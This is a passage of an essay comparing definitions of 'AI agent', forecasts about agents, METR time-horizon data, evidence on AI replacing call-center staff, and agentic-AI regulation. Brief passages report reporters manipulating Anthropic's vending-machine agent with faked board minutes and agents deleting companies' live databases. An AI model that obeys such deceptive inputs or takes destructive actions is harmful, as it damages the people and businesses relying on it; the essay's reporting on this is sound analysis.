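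Chip Huyen, who wrote the book *AI Engineering*, combined the textbook definition with the tool loop. Willison reported in January 2025 that Huyen's guide to agents describes LLM systems that plan and then run tools in a loop until they achieve a goal. The guide treats tools that only read as sensors and tools that write as actuators. In the earlier failing-test example, the tool that read the pricing file was a sensor and the one that changed the plus sign was an actuator. Running the tests was mainly sensing, although a carelessly written test can change a database.

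Huyen's division also clarifies how Ball's definition differs from Willison's. Ball requires at least one actuator, while Willison accepts an agent with only sensors. Such an agent can still give its user a wrong answer, but it can't delete a file.

### Levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, writing in February 2025, wanted a scale because they think the risk to people rises as people give up control. They adapted five levels from Hugging Face's earlier work:

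| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's path | Everything |
| Router | When a function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

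They expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy, in part because of how mistakes affect accuracy. A mistake in one tool call usually produces a visible failure that someone can fix. In a multi-step agent, later steps build on the mistake, which makes it harder to find. They reached their conclusions by sorting published statements about agents according to the human values at stake, such as safety and privacy. This method gives more support to the claim that risk rises with autonomy than to any estimate of how much it rises.

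ChatGPT Code Interpreter seems to belong at the top level because it writes and runs new code, even though it does so inside a sealed-off container. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and a sealed container is plainly a constraint. The difference affects their main recommendation, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. This would rule out ordinary coding agents under the top level's broader description, but only those that can escape their limits under the narrower definition.

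The sample code for the top level doesn't contain a loop, either. A program that writes one short script and runs it once would therefore rank above an agent that works through a hundred tool calls. The scale seems to combine how much the model decides with how many kinds of action it can take, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) distinguish an "AI agent", a single system that uses tools for a well-defined task, from "agentic AI", a group of specialised agents that divide up a larger goal, communicate and share memory. They illustrate the difference with a smart thermostat, which keeps one house at a set temperature, and a smart home in which separate agents handle weather forecasts, energy prices and security. The weather agent might warn of a heatwave so that the energy agent can cool the house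 before electricity becomes expensive.

This distinction has some practical value, because several agents can fail in ways that one can't, for example by passing errors to each other. The terms are less helpful, because Anthropic and Chase call a single agent "agentic", and Willison uses "agentic engineering" for writing software with coding agents, even a single one. The thermostat is also an odd choice for a paper that describes AI agents as systems driven by language and image models. The difference between one agent and several can also be small in the code, because a lead agent may start a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call.

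### What the definitions share and where they differ

Mitchell and colleagues collected definitions from more than 20 sources, including textbooks, research papers and company websites. They found "stark differences", but most of the descriptions implied that the system can take at least one step without input from the user. All the definitions here share a similar condition, that the system rather than a person selects at least some of its actions, but this is broad enough to include a thermostat.

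They differ on four properties:

| Definition | Mechanism | Independence from people | Duration | Yes or no, or a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-loop | An LLM, tools and a loop | Not required | Any | Yes or no |
| Independent-worker | Any AI system | Required, but the amount is unclear | Unstated, though long tasks are typical examples | Worded as yes or no |
| Control-flow | An LLM that chooses steps | Not required | Any | A degree |
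| Environment | Anything that senses and acts | Not required beyond acting | Any | Yes or no |

Independence causes the most confusion because people use "autonomous" to mean two different things. OpenAI's definition is about independence from a person, while Chase's is about independence from a path the programmer fixed. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command has little independence from a person, but it still largely chooses its own steps. The reverse is also possible. One of OpenAI's example workspace agents pulls data every Friday, makes charts, writes a summary and shares a report. It can do this with nobody present, but Anthropic would call it a workflow if its builders fixed those steps in code.

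None of the four definitions sets a minimum duration. A tool loop can finish in a few seconds, after two model calls, and a thermostat can run for years. But Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its customers used "agent" only for fully autonomous systems that operate "over extended periods". By that definition, a chatbot that runs one web search is not an agent, although it meets Willison's definition.

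## Where the choice of definition changes the answer

Two people can agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The table applies the four definitions to five systems, on the assumption that the chatbot's model requests its own searches and that the system running a business is an LLM with tools.

| System | Tool-loop | Independent-worker | Control-flow | Environment |
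|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that searches before answering | Yes | Doubtful | Somewhat | Yes |
| Fixed chain of prompts | No | Perhaps, if it runs unattended | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Depends on supervision | Largely | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| System left to run a business for weeks | Yes | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes |

The four definitions clearly agree only about the system that runs a business, which is also the hardest to build. People tend to argue when one is thinking of that system and the other of a coding agent or a chatbot.

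### Was 2025 the year of agents?

In January 2025, in *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years*, Willison headed his one-year forecast "Agents fail to happen, again". Because "agent" had so many meanings, he defined it for the forecast as an assistant that can "semi-autonomously act on your behalf". He called this the travel agent definition because people who describe it nearly always start with booking flights and hotels.

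His main reason was gullibility: LLMs treat what people and websites tell them as true, so an assistant with a credit card might buy from the first site that claimed to have the best bargains. Willison had made the same argument ten days earlier, and had begun to think that the most popular idea of agents required artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost any job a person can).

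He made two exceptions, which appear in his collected *predictions* (2026). He already believed in coding assistants, which write, run and refine code in a loop, and in research assistants, which run many searches and write up the results. Both run tools in a loop, so he was predicting success for agents as he would define them eight months later, and failure for a different kind.

In his December 2025 review of the year, *2025*, Willison judged that his forecast about agents had been "half right". Nobody had built a magic assistant like the one in the film *Her*, he wrote, but agents that do useful work through several steps of tool calls were "here", above all for coding and search. Willison (2026) was harsher about his forecasts as a whole in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, writing "With hindsight I did very badly". On the Oxide and Friends podcast that followed,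 host Bryan Cantrill called the agent forecast "right on the money". Willison replied that he had got the headline wrong, because 2025 "kind of was the year of agents", but had "nailed" the distinction between the kinds of agent that would work and the kind that wouldn't.

These verdicts differ mostly in whether they are based on the headline or the text below it. Willison and Cantrill agreed that coding agents had taken off and that a general assistant had not. But Willison's written forecast was about an assistant that acts for its user, while on the podcast a year later he remembered ruling out "human replacement agents". An agent needs much less ability to book a holiday than to replace an employee, so the later version is an easier forecast to get right.

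The argument about gullibility doesn't depend on any definition. On the podcast, Willison and Cantrill discussed an agent that Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine, first in its own offices and then at the Wall Street Journal. Within a day, reporters had got the agent to order PlayStations and dead fish. They also faked board minutes to convince it that the board had overthrown the chief executive. This supports Willison's worry, although the reporters were trying hard to trick the agent and it ran on a model from 2025.

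Willison also suggested on the podcast that coding agents had done better because programmers keep old versions of their code and can undo an agent's mistakes. Where they can't, "everything goes to pieces", and Cantrill gave the example of agents that had deleted companies' live databases. Willison added that Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, because it can do anything a person can automate with shell commands. That makes his exception for coding assistants much larger than it first looked. The same agent could book a flight if someone gave it a script, and the risk would come from the purchase rather than from running tools in a loop.

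Two measurements would do more to settle this than a better definition: how often people let an agent spend money without approving the purchase, and how often an agent makes a bad purchase when someone is trying to deceive it.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy said that what people were calling the year of agents would really be a decade. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. Karpathy meant an agent that works like an employee, and thought it would take about ten years to build what was missing. Willison agreed that this kind of agent "definitely isn't happening in 2025", but replied that coding agents that were good at running tools in a loop had already arrived. The two timelines are compatible because they refer to different kinds of agent.

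They still disagreed about how good the coding agents were. Karpathy had found Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" on his project nanochat because the models kept mistaking its unusual code for the more common kind they had seen in training. Willison wrote in January 2026 that he had written less than a tenth of his code by hand since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released in late 2025. Karpathy's complaint was about earlier models and a harder kind of project, so both reports could be accurate. A fair test would compare how long programmers take to work on several unusual codebases with and without current agents.

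Although nobody can check the ten-year forecast itself until about 2035, each item on Karpathy's list can be checked separately, and some may arrive much earlier than others.

### Are agents that replace staff still science fiction?

In September 2025, Willison dismissed agents that replace human workers as science fiction and predicted that companies relying on them would be "sorely disappointed". Whether he is still right depends on what AI can do, whether employers are cutting jobs because of it, and who is accountable for the work.

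The best evidence on ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In December 2025, Willison reproduced a METR chart that showed a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thought at the time that the horizon was doubling every seven months, but Willison wasn't convinced this would continue.

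Later reports describe faster growth, including METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in a year, compared with about 16 if it doubled every seven months. The one-year figures are projections, but even the five hours on the 2025 chart are strong evidence against the view that agents can manage only short tasks.

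A model with a 40-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours, or a week's work, and employees have to do one task after another. If each week-long task had an even chance of success and nobody corrected the failures, an agent would complete five in a row about 3% of the time. A supervisor who caught mistakes could raise that rate a lot, but the agent would then no longer be working alone.

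METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but many jobs involve similar decisions, and a coding score doesn't measure how well an agent would make them.

Employment figures don't measure whether an agent can do a whole job, because a company can cut jobs without having such an agent. If software handles the simplest tenth of customers' questions, a call center may need fewer people even though every remaining employee does something the software can't.

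Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. It also found that 63% were gradually cutting frontline numbers by not replacing people who left. According to the same press release, most of these leaders are "expanding agent responsibilities", but the "agents" there are the people who answer customers. A customer service company that says it is adding agents could therefore be hiring people or replacing them with software.

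The survey mixes cuts already made with cuts managers had only planned. S&P Global asked about the previous 12 months and found that the share of firms reporting job losses from AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. This is a difference between shares of firms, so it doesn't measure how many people lost work. Most firms had adopted AI mainly to raise productivity.

Call centers are a good test because people have expected for years that AI would replace their staff. Yet in late August, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call center employment as "still skyrocketing". Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that the Philippines had 2 million call center workers in 2025, nearly double the number in 2016, and that major American companies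 have cut thousands of support jobs at home.

Neither trend settles whether AI is replacing these workers. The Philippine figure covers one country over nine years, most of them before ChatGPT existed, and the American cuts may partly reflect work that companies moved abroad. Cheaper service may also lead companies to offer more of it, which would explain why AI hasn't reduced demand for staff everywhere. Worldwide employment figures would help distinguish jobs lost to AI from jobs moved abroad. But growth this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents have already taken over the occupation.

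"Science fiction" is now too strong if it means AI can't do several hours of skilled work or companies aren't cutting staff because of it. It still fairly describes an agent that takes over a whole job, including the judgment, and runs for weeks without help. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies with and without agents, and from counting how many cases the software finishes alone and how many staff the companies later rehire. None of this evidence affects Willison's separate point about accountability.

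### Counting and selling agents

Boris Mann's complaint about the phrase "11 AI agents" applies both to sellers who advertise a number and to buyers who ask for one. The number depends mainly on how the software is organized. A research system with one lead agent and five sub-agents counts as one product or six agents. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that early versions of its system sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query. A bug could therefore increase the number of agents without improving the answer.

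A buyer can learn very little about what a piece of software does from the number of agents that built it, as two attempts to build a web browser show. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described a browser project in which thousands of agents, running in parallel, wrote about 1.6 million lines of code. A programmer called embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, spent three days building a browser of 20,000 lines with a single Codex agent. Willison tried it on his own blog, where it displayed nearly everything correctly, and wrote that he had expected a project like this to need many agents and millions of lines. The two browsers may still differ in what they can do.

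longform.social's *I counted nine kinds of agents* endorses Willison's definition but says that people who use it can still easily misunderstand each other, because products called agents differ in their design, how they fail and who buys them. For example, a coding agent and a customer service agent can both run tools in a loop, but a buyer of the first needs to know whether the code passes its tests, while a buyer of the second needs to know whether the agent can issue refunds.

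People often suspect that sellers relabel ordinary software as agents, and one case from banking comes close. The Bank of Singapore announced a tool that writes reports on where clients' wealth came from. The bank said that agentic systems pursue goals with "intelligent initiative" and can "independently start tasks". In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object that this tool does nothing until a member of staff uploads documents.

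That undercuts the claim of initiative, but it doesn't show that the tool is ordinary software, since a coding agent also waits for someone to give it a task. The tool meets the tool-loop definition if the bank's model chooses which sources to consult and reads the results before continuing, but it is a workflow if the programmer fixed every step. Osmond and Jego cite the press release, not the code, so their case is good evidence that the marketing was exaggerated but only weak evidence that ordinary software was relabelled as an agent.

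A buyer could settle the matter by asking for the log of a typical run, which would show whether the model or the programmer chose each step, which tools the software used and where a person had to help. The buyer should also ask for the list of permissions, since a single log can't show everything the software could have done.

### What the rules cover

A regulator's definition of an agent can determine who has to follow a rule. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers guidance for organisations that use agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". It lists features agents usually have, such as planning and acting with some independence over several steps toward a user's goal, and then focuses on agents built on language models.

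Osmond and Jego compared 11 official and private frameworks in March 2026 and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The table shows how the main European, British and American texts they examined treat a single model running tools in a loop. It also includes Singapore's new framework.

| Text | How it describes agentic AI | Does it include a single tool loop? |
|---|---|---|
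| EU AI Act | No separate definition; covers AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, as an AI system |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | An orchestrator that coordinates several agents | Not as "agentic AI", only as an "AI agent" |
| European Commission's landscape report | "A multi-agent system" with a subtask for each agent | No |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Language models combined with other tools, able to plan and act | Probably |
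| US standards institute NIST | No separate definition; covers AI systems generally | Yes, as an AI system |
| Singapore's IMDA | Systems that plan over several steps, using AI agents | Yes |

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that IMDA updated its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 organisations. It also reports that the French data protection authority has issued a note on agentic AI, as its Spanish counterpart had already done.

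Osmond and Jego think narrow definitions are dangerous. They say that if regulators reserve "agentic AI" for the most autonomous systems or for groups of agents, this creates a "de facto safe harbour" for a single model that plans and acts over several steps. Such a model already has tools and a loop, which Osmond and Jego consider the source of the risk. One model that can write to a live database may do more damage than ten that only pass messages to each other.

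This is a good argument against counting models, but "safe harbour" overstates the present problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor's description isn't binding, and the AI Act still covers a single tool loop as an AI system, with duties that depend on its use. A safe harbour would exist if a law imposed duties only on "agentic AI" and adopted the narrow definition.

The paper's proposed definition has a similar weakness. It requires "minimal human intervention" once someone has set the objectives, which could exclude a coding agent that asks for approval before every command. A company could then avoid a rule based on this definition by adding an approval button that its staff press without reading the requests. The requirement also makes autonomy a matter of degree, although Osmond and Jego criticise official texts for doing this and argue that the loop is a difference in kind.

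A regulator could avoid these problems by using the bare tool-loop test, much as Reid and colleagues did in their report for the Australian government. That test is hard to evade by adding approvals or removing sub-agents. But it would cover a chatbot that looks up restaurants and treat it the same as an agent that can empty a bank account. It would also miss a workflow that sends payments every Friday in an order fixed by a programmer, even though a wrong payment costs just as much whether a programmer or a model chose the steps.

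IMDA deals with this by separating what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do (its action-space) from how far it decides when and how to act (its autonomy). For example, an agent that can make payments has a large action-space even if a person approves each payment, and an unsupervised agent in a sealed-off container has a small one. IMDA also considers whether an agent's actions are reversible, and recommends human approval for irreversible or high-stakes ones.

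Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at permissions and containers, and this comes close to that. They criticize Singapore's 2020 framework, but IMDA had published a newer one two months before their paper.

A regulator could combine the two approaches. It could use the loop to identify systems that need testing over whole runs because nobody fixed their steps in advance, and use permissions and reversibility to decide how strict the controls should be. Payment rules could also apply to workflows. Records of real accidents would help test this by showing whether the harmful systems had a loop, what they had permission to do and whether a person had approved the action. If permissions predicted the damage much better than the loop did, a law could omit the definition of "agent".
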